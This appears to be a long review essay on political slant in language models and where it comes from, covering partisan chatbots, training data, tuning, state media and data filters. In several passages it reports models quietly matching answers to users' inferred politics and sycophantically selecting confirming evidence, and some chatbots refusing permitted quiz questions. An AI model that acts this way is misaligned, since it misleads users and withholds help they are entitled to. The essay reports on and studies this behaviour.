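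The researchers labelled each person with political tags, such as support for the European Union or opposition to it. They used 61 tags and calculated each model's average rating for every tag. One dimension, running roughly from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, accounted for 54.7% of the variation. A second, which had more to do with attitudes to China and free markets, accounted for another 11.3%.

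The differences between models from different countries were large and mostly unsurprising. American models answering in English were much more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models answering in Chinese were. The Chinese models were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Even the same model answered differently depending on the language of the question.

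Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini described people associated with equality and sustainability more favourably, while xAI's Grok did the same for those associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. Among the Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen was comparatively favourable to the United States and Europe, while Baidu's Wenxiaoyan was comparatively favourable to China and Russia.

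This is good evidence that models differ, but weaker evidence that they reflect their creators' ideology. Buyl and colleagues compared the results with each company's location and reputation, without measuring what the creators believe, and the match was imperfect. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models came out close to xAI's, and Meta's were closer to Google's, which few people would have predicted from the companies' politics. Each model also rated its own descriptions, so part of the difference may come from how the models rated the descriptions rather than how they wrote them. Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify causes, and the models date from 2024 or earlier.

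*Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, looked for variety within American politics by giving two political quizzes to seven chatbots. Five were mainstream: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and Grok. The others were Arya, from the conservative social network Gab, and Truth Search, from Donald Trump's network Truth Social. One quiz, the Political Compass Test, has 62 statements and gives an economic and a social score. The other, from the Pew Research Center, sorts people into types from "progressive left" to "faith and flag conservative". The researchers asked every question three times, each time in a new chat, and used the most common answer. If a chatbot refused, they repeated the instruction up to five times.

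The mainstream chatbots mostly still leaned left when they answered. Gemini consistently refused to answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, refused much more often than the version before it. Grok had moved to the right on the Political Compass Test since an earlier study, but Pew's quiz classed it as an "establishment liberal".

Arya was the most conservative of the seven on both quizzes. Asked to rate the parties out of 100, it gave the Democrats 20 and the Republicans 70, while nearly all the others gave both parties 50 or declined. But Arya's answers to 42.5% of the questions changed between attempts, and some were garbled, such as "ly agreeStrong" for "Strongly agree". Truth Search cited a handful of conservative outlets, often on unrelated subjects, but Pew's quiz classed its answers as "outsider left". It runs on Perplexity, an AI search service,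 and Truth Social seems to have changed little apart from the sources.

Political quizzes are a rough measure, as Brookings acknowledges, but garbled answers are a defect whatever the quiz measures. A choice of models doesn't serve both sides equally if only one side's options work well. At that time, progressives could choose among several of the best products on the market, while conservatives who wanted a chatbot that reflected their views could choose Arya, which often gave contradictory answers, or Truth Search, whose answers mostly weren't conservative.

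Later tests also found that models from different companies often had similar leanings. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports that six models all scored left of centre on the Political Compass Test by default. China's DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored −1.23 on a scale from −2 to +2. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compared six chatbots on the issues in that year's Swedish election. Claude, Gemini, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral had similar profiles. GPT stood out mainly for being more neutral, and Grok for its positions on migration, crime and gender.

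These results are compatible with those of Buyl and colleagues. Someone who wants a different account of the Hong Kong protests can probably get one from a Chinese model, but switching to one makes much less difference to answers about taxes or abortion. This may be because developers everywhere train on similar web text.

Some researchers go further and describe language models as an "Artificial Hivemind" whose members give nearly the same answers to open-ended requests. The evidence for this is disputed. It relies partly on a similarity score, and pairs of answers that score above 0.8 are counted as convergent. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) found that 20–32% of pairs that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt also scored above 0.8. An essay for a wealth tax and an essay against it would share much of their vocabulary, so a high score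 does not prove that they agree. The reanalysis does not settle whether the hivemind exists, but it found that better prompts reliably made answers more diverse.

### What people do when they can choose

A common objection is that people will choose models that tell them what they already believe. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) tested this with two chatbots built to check political headlines, one left-leaning and one right-leaning. In one of its two experiments, 293 Americans chose a chatbot after seeing examples of the news outlets each one used. Most liberals (88.8%) and moderates (75.4%) chose the left-leaning one, while most conservatives (64.2%) chose the right-leaning one.

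The results after people chose a chatbot were more encouraging. Trust in a headline fell by an average of 0.85 points on a five-point scale when the chosen chatbot correctly called it false, and rose by 1.09 when the chatbot correctly called it true. In the other experiment, 412 people used both chatbots, and the one from the opposing side was nearly as effective. It was less effective mainly for true headlines that were far from the participant's own politics. So a partisan chatbot can correct its own side's errors, and people will often accept a correction from the opposing side's chatbot.

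However, He and colleagues had told both chatbots to consult professional fact-checkers where possible, and both were usually right. A commercial partisan chatbot might be less careful, and people believed the study's chatbots even when they were wrong. Among those who had chosen their chatbot, trust in a true headline fell by 1.02 points if the chatbot called it false. Correction by a chatbot from the other side may also not work for everyone. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), with 336 participants, some people with extreme views seemed to become more entrenched when a chatbot disagreed with them, though this finding was exploratory.

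A matched model can also mislead without saying anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes how this works. A model that wants for nothing but agreement picks evidence that fits the user's belief, and the user treats it as a fair sample. Suppose a woman thinks it 60% likely that a new bus lane has reduced traffic. If it has, each study of the lane has a 70% chance of supporting her; if it hasn't, the chance is 30%. Her model shows her three supportive studies. If she assumes that it picked them at random, she should multiply her odds of 60 to 40 by 7/3 for each study:

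(60/40) × (7/3)³ ≈ 19

At odds of 19 to 1, she is now 95% sure. But a model that always looks for supportive studies could have shown her three of them even if the lane had failed. If she had known how it chose them, she would have had little reason to move from 60%. This is a good argument for combining matching with disclosure, if the disclosure covers how the model selects evidence and the user remembers to allow for it.

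Many people will not choose. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, surveyed 2,002 British adults and found that 74.8% of those who used chatbots at least weekly did not change the default tone settings. People might care more about a political setting than about whether a chatbot sounds friendly. But the respondents came from an online panel, whose members are probably more comfortable with technology than most people, so the share of the public that keeps the defaults may be even higher. Even when alternatives are available, the default settings of a few popular products will probably determine most of the political answers people read.

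Models also match their answers to users' politics without being asked. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), researchers entered political statements into ChatGPT's custom instructions and memory, then asked it eight questions on other topics. The answers shifted towards the politics the statements implied. With no statements, they most resembled the answers for left-leaning users. The 2026 audit of six models found a similar shift when the person asking seemed to be conservative. A label based on default answers would therefore misdescribe what many users see, and those users may not know that the answers have been matched to their politics.

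### Who would supply the variety

Few companies can afford to train a leading model, so a market in models may never be as varied as the press. LeCun's answer is open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain, so a small organisation can change a model's politics without paying for pretraining. He also supports Project Tapestry, an open-source effort which, according to TechCentral.ie, aims to bring together the views of assistants from different cultures. But French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* observes that the most advanced open models now come from Chinese laboratories. People who retrain these models can change the slant the laboratories built in, but they have to notice it first, and Truth Search suggests that changing the sources alone is not enough.

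Another reply is that one product can serve many points of view. OpenAI's *The power of personalized AI* (2025) says that two people's customised versions of ChatGPT may respond very differently, "and that's very much by design". The Swedish election study suggests that this is possible, since the models generally followed explicit instructions to argue for or against a position. But OpenAI's published rules still tell ChatGPT to "assume an objective point of view" by default. Most people keep the defaults, so someone still has to decide what counts as objective.

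*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) proposes that chatbots show several personas side by side by default, each with a different perspective. Users would see disagreement without having to look for it, which partly answers the worry about defaults. But the same company would usually write all the personas, and it could make its favourite the most persuasive. The paper acknowledges that researchers have seldom tested such designs on actual users.

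Defenders of choice can concede all these weaknesses and still argue that one enforced standard would be worse. Buyl and colleagues warn that because neutrality is so poorly defined, whoever enforces it can use it to suppress opponents. Official standards also raise free-speech objections. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) points out that enforced neutrality makes sensitive subjects hard for users to explore, and that the restrictions can spread to related but harmless subjects.

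Brookings draws nearly the opposite conclusion from its comparison. It expects rival partisan chatbots to deepen polarisation, and wants developers to reduce slant and agree on a shared way to measure it. A shared test would serve both positions, provided that nobody requires a particular score, because users choosing a model by its slant also need measurements they can compare. The disagreement is over what a developer should do after a test shows that its model leans. Brookings wants the developer to reduce the lean, while Buyl and colleagues want the developer to disclose it.

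## Whether slant comes from the training data or from the people who tune the model

A developer who wants to reduce a model's slant, or disclose its source, has to know which stage of training produced it. If the slant comes from the pretraining text, the developer has to change a collection of billions of documents and repeat the most expensive stage of training. If it comes from post-training, a few thousand different examples might be enough. A company can also plausibly blame society for a slant absorbed from the web, but it is harder to do so when the slant comes from examples, raters and written rules that the company chose itself.

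### How text becomes a tendency

Pretraining rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its text. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 passages about rent control praise it and 400 criticise it, and that nothing earlier in a passage shows which kind it is. If the model gives praise a probability of q, its average error, in the measure that pretraining uses, is

−0.6 × ln(q) − 0.4 × ln(1 − q)

This is smallest when q is 0.6, so training pushes the model towards praising rent control 60% of the time. A chatbot that always writes the most likely continuation will turn this mild majority into a strong slant, praising rent control every time.

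Passages contain clues about their authors, and a model learns to use them. It may continue a tenants' newsletter with praise for a policy and a landlords' newsletter with criticism of it. A base model's politics are therefore more like a collection of tendencies than a single opinion, which makes them hard to measure.

The text also doesn't contain opinions in the same proportions as people hold them. One reason is that some people can't safely write what they think, so developers who collect text in many languages get text shaped by other countries' laws. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a multilingual model, gives the example of Russia, where the law effectively makes it a crime to contradict the state's position on LGBT rights. Russian web pages on the subject therefore mostly give the state's view, whatever Russians believe. The model's developers filtered their Russian text for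 this reason.

### Early evidence for both explanations

In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) showed that text alone can transmit human associations. They studied GloVe, a program much simpler than a language model. It gives each word a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it, so words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. The researchers could then check, for example, whether the names of flowers were closer to pleasant words than the names of insects were.

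They were, as they are for people in the Implicit Association Test, which times how quickly people pair words. GloVe also reproduced associations about race and gender, and some that were accurate, such as which occupations employ more women. Nobody had rated GloVe's answers or given it rules of conduct, so these associations must have come from its training text. But associating words is very different from taking a position on immigration. According to Princeton Engineering's *Biased bots*, Narayanan wanted developers to treat such associations "as part of the language" rather than remove them, and to decide explicitly which ones a system may act on.

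In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), Feng, Park and colleagues tested whether political slant in training text carries over to a model. They continued the pretraining of two early language models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of similar size: left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news, and Reddit discussions with the same three leanings. Before and after this training, they gave the models the Political Compass Test, which has two scores that each run from −10 to +10. Left-leaning text generally moved the models left, and right-leaning text moved them right. The largest shift was in RoBERTa's social score, which went from 2.97 (conservative) to −3.03 (liberal) after training on left-leaning Reddit discussions.

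Most of the other shifts were small. Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points on average, and news text moved it by 0.64. Feng and colleagues suspected that a little extra text cannot easily undo the original pretraining. If so, the experiment shows that text can cause slant but probably understates how much the original text caused.

Evidence for the other explanation came the same year from *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023). The paper compares nine models' answers to 1,498 questions from American opinion polls with the answers of 60 demographic groups. A model scores 1 if it spreads its answers over the options exactly as the group does. If a question has four ordered options and the model always picks the option next to the one everyone in the group chose, it scores 1 − 1/3, or 0.67.

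OpenAI's base model davinci was about equally close to very conservative people (0.772) and very liberal people (0.768). The later text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had tuned with human feedback, was further from both groups (0.661 and 0.711), but it had moved about twice as far from the conservatives. Tuned models were also closer to educated and wealthy people than base models were. One reason for the lower scores is that text-davinci-003 tended to give a single answer where people disagree. For example, it expressed approval of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time.

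This comparison suggests that tuning matters, but it can't isolate the effect because companies had published too little about how these models were related. Santurkar and colleagues could not even be sure that all their base models were untuned.

### Counting the politics in training data

Researchers can now inspect the training data of some open models. Ceron and colleagues chose Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, three model families that share no training text. They sampled between about 145,000 and 474,000 English documents from each of six datasets, leaving out collections of code and mathematics. Two language models then labelled every document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

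| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Main pretraining of Olmo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | End of Olmo 3's pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining of Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining of Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Olmo 3 sample answers | Supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.29 |
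| Olmo 3 answer pairs | Preference training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.47 |

The classifiers miss a larger share of left-leaning text than of right-leaning text, so the true ratios may be higher than those in the table. On human-labelled news articles, they correctly identified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, mostly misclassifying the rest as neutral. On a small set of web documents, they identified 89% of the right-leaning documents and 81% of the left-leaning ones.

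Mistakes about neutral documents could distort the ratios in either direction. In the news test, the classifiers gave 14% of the neutral articles a political label. Ordinary web pages must be easier to classify, since only 6% of the documents in Dolma 3 got a political label. But about 94% were neutral, so if the classifiers mislabelled even 2% of those, nearly a third of the documents labelled political would be errors. Ceron and colleagues also counted news articles by the known leaning of their outlets, which doesn't depend on the classifiers, and left-leaning articles were again more common in the three pretraining datasets they checked.

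The post-training data contain less political content, but that content is much more lopsided, plausibly because many of Olmo 3's sample answers came from other companies' chatbots. If those chatbots already leaned left, the Olmo team would have passed the lean on to its model without choosing to. Because tuning also works through data, it is hard to separate the influence of the data from that of the people who tune the model.

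### How closely the models match their data

Ceron and colleagues then compared the documents with the models' positions on eight policy issues, including migration, welfare and the environment. They scored each dataset on each issue by subtracting the number of opposing documents from the number of supporting ones and dividing by their total. A dataset with 700 documents in favour of stricter environmental rules and 300 against would score (700 − 300)/1,000, or +0.4.

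To score the models, they used 239 statements from online voting guides in seven European countries. They put each statement in 72 different ways to guard against a result that depends on one wording. They collected 30 answers to each version, or 2,160 answers per statement from each model.

The models mostly supported the same positions as their training documents. The average correlation was 0.88, where 1 means the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly. It was already 0.92 between the Olmo 3 base model and its main pretraining data, and it reached 0.96 between the fine-tuned model and the fine-tuning data. The exception was Pythia, which had a correlation of 0.66 that was not statistically significant and gave many unusable answers.

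Each of these correlations is based on only eight points, so the estimates are imprecise. For Falcon 2, the plausible range runs from 0.46 to 0.98. Even with more issues, the correlations couldn't show which text shaped a model, because the datasets are too similar. The four pretraining datasets have an average correlation of 0.96 with one another, and the post-training data lean the same way on every issue. A model would therefore probably match a dataset it had never seen almost as well as its own.

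A correlation also doesn't measure how strong the positions are. If a base model scored 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on three issues, and tuning raised the scores to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, the slant would triple but the correlation with the training data would stay the same. In Olmo 3, the direction stayed the same at every stage, but the base model's positions were weak. The study therefore supports the claim that the direction is present before tuning, but it doesn't show how much of the final strength tuning adds. Ceron and colleagues call the relationship an association, not a cause.

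### Comparing models before and after tuning

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion about slant towards countries. They compared the base and tuned versions of seven models from seven companies. This avoids a problem that Buyl and colleagues described in their study of models' ideologies, which is that a company's location affects its training text, choice of languages and moderation rules all at once. A base model and its tuned version share the same pretraining, so any difference between them must come from what the company did afterwards.

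The researchers wrote 79 short stories about conflicts, with blanks for the countries. In one, a military aircraft from country A enters the airspace of country B, which shoots it down. They filled the blanks with 28 pairs of countries, made the model choose which country had acted more justifiably, A or B, and recorded the probability it gave to each letter. Because models can favour whichever country comes first, they also swapped the order. As a further check, they asked which country had acted less justifiably, since the answer should reverse if the model really prefers one country. The main results use the 31 stories in which the answer usually reversed.

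They reported the results in log-odds:

log-odds = ln(probability of choosing China / probability of choosing the other country)

A score of zero means no preference, and a positive score means a preference for China. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15 before tuning, which is a 46% chance of choosing China. After tuning it scored +2.91, which is a 95% chance.

| Chinese model | Before tuning | After tuning |
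|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | −0.15 | +2.91 |
| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | −1.47 | −0.10 |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 |

The three Western models, from Meta, Google and the French company Mistral, all moved against China. Bladon and Bent count this as a shift towards the maker's side, so all seven models except Yi fit the pattern.

The pattern holds for six of the seven models, but that is a small sample. If each model had moved in a random direction, a split at least this uneven, for or against the pattern, would occur one time in eight (p = 0.125). A test that accounts for the size of the shifts gives stronger evidence (p = 0.032), although Qwen's huge shift contributes a lot to the average. GLM is also a doubtful case, because its base model behaved so unlike the other six that the researchers suspect Zhipu had already included some instruction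 data in its training. Without GLM, the pattern would hold for five of six models, and a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would occur by chance about 22% of the time.

"Towards the maker's side" also overstates the results. Only Qwen ended up clearly in favour of China. Mistral's tuned model was unfavourable to France (−1.46) when answering in English, but became favourable (+0.45) when the researchers translated the stories into French.

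Qwen's result is much more robust than the general pattern. When Bladon and Bent told it to answer as neutrally as possible, its preference on the main question fell from +3.09 to +1.37 but didn't disappear. It also preferred "Zhaodong", an invented country with a Chinese-sounding name, to "Bretherland", so it was not just repeating training data about China's conduct. But when the models could explain their reasoning in a sentence or two before choosing, Qwen's score dropped to +0.84, and its final choices were split almost evenly between China and the other countries. People usually read a chatbot's reasoning along with its answer, so the forced choice probably exaggerates the slant they would see.

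### Why the two results can both be right

The studies don't directly contradict each other, because they measured different things. A company could easily change its model's answers about China while leaving its answers about welfare alone. Chinese developers have a particular reason to do so. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* notes that Chinese regulations require companies to restrict politically sensitive content, and no comparable rule governs a model's answers about free childcare.

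The disagreement that remains is about base models, which already have political positions according to Ceron and colleagues and are close to neutral between countries according to Bladon and Bent. A forced choice can make a base model look more neutral than it is. Suppose half of a model's relevant training text comes from writers who side with China 95% of the time, and half from writers who side with China 5% of the time. If a story gives no clue about its author, the model should choose China with a probability of

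0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 5% = 50%

Its log-odds would be zero, although neither group of writers is neutral. Suppose post-training then teaches the model to write like the group that favours China. The log-odds would rise to ln(95/5), or +2.94, which is almost exactly Qwen's value. The slant wouldn't have appeared without post-training, but post-training would have produced it by selecting something the model had learned in pretraining. The post-training examples might not need to mention China. A polite official tone could be enough if the writers who use it mostly take China's side.

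There is no proof that this happened to Qwen, but some of the evidence fits. Qwen could only have learned in pretraining that "Zhaodong" sounds Chinese, so even if tuning created the preference, the preference relies on an older association. Mistral favored different sides in English and French, which also suggests that one model can contain several tendencies and that the language of the question helps select one. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that post-training may reveal an existing preference instead of creating a new one. They think Qwen's base model counts against this, because it nearly always answered A or B as asked and still showed no preference. But the imaginary model above would also answer as asked without showing a preference.

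Some base models were also hard to measure. Mistral's gave the letters A and B a combined probability of 0.04%, so it would almost always have written something else. The difference in probability between the two letters is therefore weak evidence of which countries it favors.

### What the examples and the raters contribute

Experiments that change only the tuning and keep the base model fixed can show how much tuning can shift a model's slant. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through post-training, repeatedly asking them 550 questions on topics such as abortion and immigration. The biggest changes came early in supervised fine-tuning, and their direction depended on the training examples. Training one Llama model on conversations between real users and GPT-3.5 raised the neutral share of its answers on immigration by 38 percentage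 points, mostly in the first tenth of the training. When the examples were instead generated by another program to teach general skills, the neutral share hardly changed and support for immigration rose by 15 points.

Nobody had designed either dataset to teach a view on immigration. GPT-3.5 often gave cautious answers, and the model trained on them became cautious too. This is an example of unintended slant from tuning.

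The preference training that followed usually changed less. Bhatia and colleagues explain that the preferred and rejected answers in common datasets tend to take the same political position, so choosing between them teaches the model about style and helpfulness. When they built pairs whose answers took opposite positions, preference training did change the model's views. They describe the changes from the ordinary data as minimal, which is a little too strong, because one method raised support for action on climate change by 27 points.

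Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, varied the political balance of the training examples. They found 200 poll questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans gave different answers, and reworded some of them to build 11 training sets, with the share of Democratic answers ranging from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. They made similar sets for differences in education and religion, and trained three base models on them.

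The experiment suggests what could happen if 70% of the people who judge a model's answers came from one political side. When 70% of the training examples favored one side, the model agreed with that side more than 70% of the time on the questions covered in training. The imbalance also spread, more weakly, to questions that the training had not covered. Letting the models reason before answering brought them closer to the actual mixture. Real raters mostly judge answers on nonpolitical topics such as recipes and spreadsheets, though, so their politics have fewer chances to affect the result than in the experiment.

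The training method made a large difference. The researchers gave some models a strong preference for one party and then tried to remove it with balanced examples. A second round of supervised fine-tuning worked well. Direct preference optimisation, the method used for Olmo 3, barely reduced the preference, which disappeared only when the examples clearly favoured the opposing party. So a preference learned at an earlier stage can survive a later one even if the later examples are balanced.

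Liu and colleagues also used the slanted models as teachers for smaller ones, which picked up the slant even though their training material contained no explicit questions of opinion. The opinions of other companies' raters may therefore have influenced Olmo 3 indirectly, through the models that wrote and judged its training examples.

### Reward models carry pretraining into tuning

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found that raters' judgements don't fully determine a reward model's values. Developers usually make a reward model by retraining an existing language model. The paper compared two that the same developer had trained on the same judgements, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. When they scored one-word answers to a question about "the greatest thing ever", the Gemma-based model gave its highest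 scores to versions of "Love", while the Llama-based model favoured "Freedom".

Across ten leading reward models, those built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, and those built on Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships. The Llama and Gemma base models showed the same difference.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models, built on Llama and Gemma, on identical data. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to bring them close together. When they added reward models built on Qwen, 100,000 comparisons did not close the gap. "Love" and "Freedom" are not party positions, but these results make the base model a likely source of the left lean that Fulay and colleagues found in reward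 models trained only on facts.

The standard theory of this kind of training shows why the two stages are so hard to separate. In the ideal case, the tuned model's preference between two answers, A and B, is

log-odds after tuning = log-odds before tuning + β × (reward for A − reward for B)

where β sets how strongly the reward counts. The first term comes from pretraining. The second looks like the raters' contribution, but if the reward model has kept some of its own base model's preferences, part of it comes from pretraining as well. A comparison of models before and after tuning would attribute the whole of the second term to the people who did the tuning.

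### What written guidelines can change

Written instructions provide the clearest case of slant that doesn't come from training data. The public version of Grok was much more slanted than the business version, which ran without the public version's system prompt. Both versions use the same model, so training data can't explain the difference.

The effect of guidelines used during training is harder to establish, because companies seldom publish a model trained with a guideline alongside one trained without it. Bladon and Bent found that Qwen favours China, but could not tell whether Alibaba intended this or whether it was a side effect of training the model to be helpful, harmless or careful about what it refuses. Their instruction to be neutral removed a little over half of Qwen's preference on one question and about a third on the other, which gives a rough idea of how much a one-sentence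 instruction can reduce an existing slant.

### State media in the training data

Some organisations influence models they have no part in building. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how the Chinese government's control of the press affects models made elsewhere. They searched CulturaX, an open training dataset drawn largely from the web, for long passages that matched either news articles that followed government scripts or articles from an app that teaches official ideology.

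Waight and colleagues found about 3.1 million matching documents, which is 1.64% of the Chinese part of the dataset and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention certain political leaders or institutions, up to 24% matched. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest were copies elsewhere on the web, so a developer who blocked the known sites would miss most of them.

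The training data for commercial models evidently included such material too. Given the first half of a distinctive phrase from the state collections, models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed it correctly 3–10% of the time, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the dataset.

To find out whether the material changes a model's answers, the researchers continued the pretraining of Llama 2, whose original training data contained little Chinese. They trained one version on scripted news, another on unscripted news from the same controlled press on similar topics and dates, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages, then gave every version the same English post-training. When asked in Chinese, the model trained on only 6,400 scripted articles gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original did in almost 80% of comparisons. The other two collections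 had a weaker effect. Asked whether China is an autocracy, the model trained on 64,000 web pages answered that it is, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy.

The experiment changed only the pretraining text, and the resulting slant survived ordinary post-training. This refutes the strong claim that slant towards a country can only come from tuning. The amounts are less informative, because text added at the end of pretraining, in a language the model has seen little of, probably has more influence than the same text mixed into trillions of words. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how closely the experiment resembles commercial training.

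They looked for the same effect in commercial models by asking questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which was which, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, the figure was about 50%. Across 37 countries where one language dominates, models' answers in the local language also tended to be more favourable to the government where the press was less free. The team later repeated the audits on newer models and found a similar pattern.

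Differences between languages are weaker evidence than the Llama experiment because they may have other causes. Chinese writers who have never seen a government script may also be more favourable to China than English writers are, and companies may tune their models differently for each language. But it's hard to see why OpenAI's or Anthropic's raters would want answers in Turkmen to favour the government of Turkmenistan. For those models, the training data is the more plausible explanation.

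### An experiment that could settle the question

Each of these experiments changed only one stage. Waight and colleagues changed the pretraining text, Liu and colleagues changed the tuning, and Christian and colleagues compared base models under the same preference training. To measure how much each stage contributes, researchers would have to change both in the same experiment. They could pretrain models from scratch on two collections of text that differ only in political balance, then tune one copy of each model on each of two sets of examples that also differ only in their politics.

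| Pretraining text | Tuning examples | Final lean if pretraining decides | Final lean if tuning decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | Left | Left |
| Left | Right | Left | Right |
| Right | Left | Right | Left |
| Right | Right | Right | Right |

The two middle rows are the informative ones. The actual result would probably fall between the last two columns, and the researchers could then measure how far each stage moved the models. They should repeat the training several times to rule out chance, and test both domestic policy and conflicts between countries, since the answer may well differ between the two. They would also need to test the base models in many contexts, such as a newspaper column, a forum argument and an official statement, because otherwise a model with two opposed tendencies would again look neutral.

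Waight and colleagues considered training many large models from scratch but judged it too expensive. Small models would be affordable, though they may not behave like large ones. Bladon and Bent recommend the cheaper step of running their test on models like Olmo, whose developers have released versions from each stage of training. This would show when a preference appears, but not what would have happened with different text. To vary the text, researchers could use the open collection of 118 million state media articles described in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) to build training sets that favour different governments.

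The result would also depend on how much the researchers made their datasets differ. If the two pretraining collections were nearly alike and the two sets of tuning examples were opposites, tuning would seem to decide everything. Realistic proportions would make the comparison fairer. Researchers could start from Ceron and colleagues' counts, which were roughly two left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one in pretraining data and four to six in tuning data.

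## Whether content filters treat speakers and viewpoints alike

Filters can also give a model a slant, by deleting one group's writing before training or by blocking one side's requests afterwards. Data filters determine what a model learns from, moderation classifiers block requests and draft answers, and refusals work like a filter that post-training builds into the model. People who call a filter biased usually mean that it lacks neutrality of procedure, because it treats the same words differently depending on who wrote them or whom they are about. Researchers have found clear examples of this, but they have also published many lopsided figures that could have other explanations.

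### Data filters that use word lists

The simplest data filter is a list of forbidden words. A program deletes any page that contains one of them, whatever the context. Google used a list of mostly sexual terms, known as the Shutterstock list, to clean C4, a large collection of web text.

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, tested the Shutterstock list and a list of hateful terms on about 514,000 web pages, looking only at sentences that named a person. The Shutterstock list's five most frequent matches included "dick", which is also short for Richard, and the hate list's top five included "married to".

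Such mistakes matter more because they don't affect everyone equally. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) found that the Shutterstock list had removed a disproportionate share of the C4 documents in African American English, a variety of English with its own grammatical rules. In "he be driving", for example, "be" means that he drives regularly. The list had also removed harmless writing by gay people and sex educators.

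In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis by comparing versions of C4 with and without the word list applied. Using a classifier, they counted 447,032 documents in African American English without the list and 280,604 with it. The list removed 37% of these documents, compared with less than 8% of all documents. African American English made up no more than about 0.2% of the documents in any of the 12 training collections they examined.

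The 37% figure is less certain than it looks, because native speakers recognised African American English in fewer than half of a sample of the documents the classifier had picked out. Many of the others were lists of search terms or the names of rappers. The filtering list also partly worked as intended, since the readers found fewer texts that reinforced stereotypes in the filtered version than in the unfiltered one.

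In Stranisci and Hardmeier's test, the Shutterstock list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Much of this gap probably comes from pornography, which the list was meant to remove, since "pornographic actor" was the occupation that filters removed most often among Western women. Even so, a model trained on the remaining text will have seen fewer sentences about women.

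### Data filters that use approved samples

Other data filters keep the pages that resemble an approved sample. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish ordinary web pages from approved text, such as Wikipedia articles and pages that Reddit users had recommended. OpenAI then removed pages that looked too different from the approved text. Olmo 3's quality score works in much the same way. Such a classifier learns whatever separates the two sets of examples, which may be topic, vocabulary or formality.

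In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's filter and ran it on articles from American high school newspapers. Although the filter had no information about the schools, it gave higher scores to newspapers from larger schools and from wealthier, better educated and more urban areas.

More recent tests suggest that the direction of the bias depends on the filter. Stranisci and Hardmeier built one quality filter from Wikipedia and another from pages recommended on Reddit. Both removed more mentions of men than of women, the opposite of what the word list did. The Reddit filter removed 44.6% of mentions of Western men and 33.1% of mentions of Western women. It was also a poor safety filter, since it discarded 45% of all sentences but kept 69% of those that a word list or toxicity classifier had flagged as harmful.

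Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters for language, toxicity and quality on web pages. Thirteen were more likely to remove text classed as African American English than text classed as the English of white Americans. Two of the three exceptions included Wikipedia in their approved sample, which is surprising because Wikipedia contains very little African American English.

This is decent evidence of a general pattern, but it doesn't isolate the effect of dialect. The pages classed as African American English were about a third shorter on average, and some of them were probably lists of rappers again. Within African American English, most filters scored transcripts of ordinary conversation higher than song lyrics or tweets. Few such transcripts are online, so finding new sources might add more natural African American English to a training set than adjusting the filters would.

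### How a policy becomes a moderation decision

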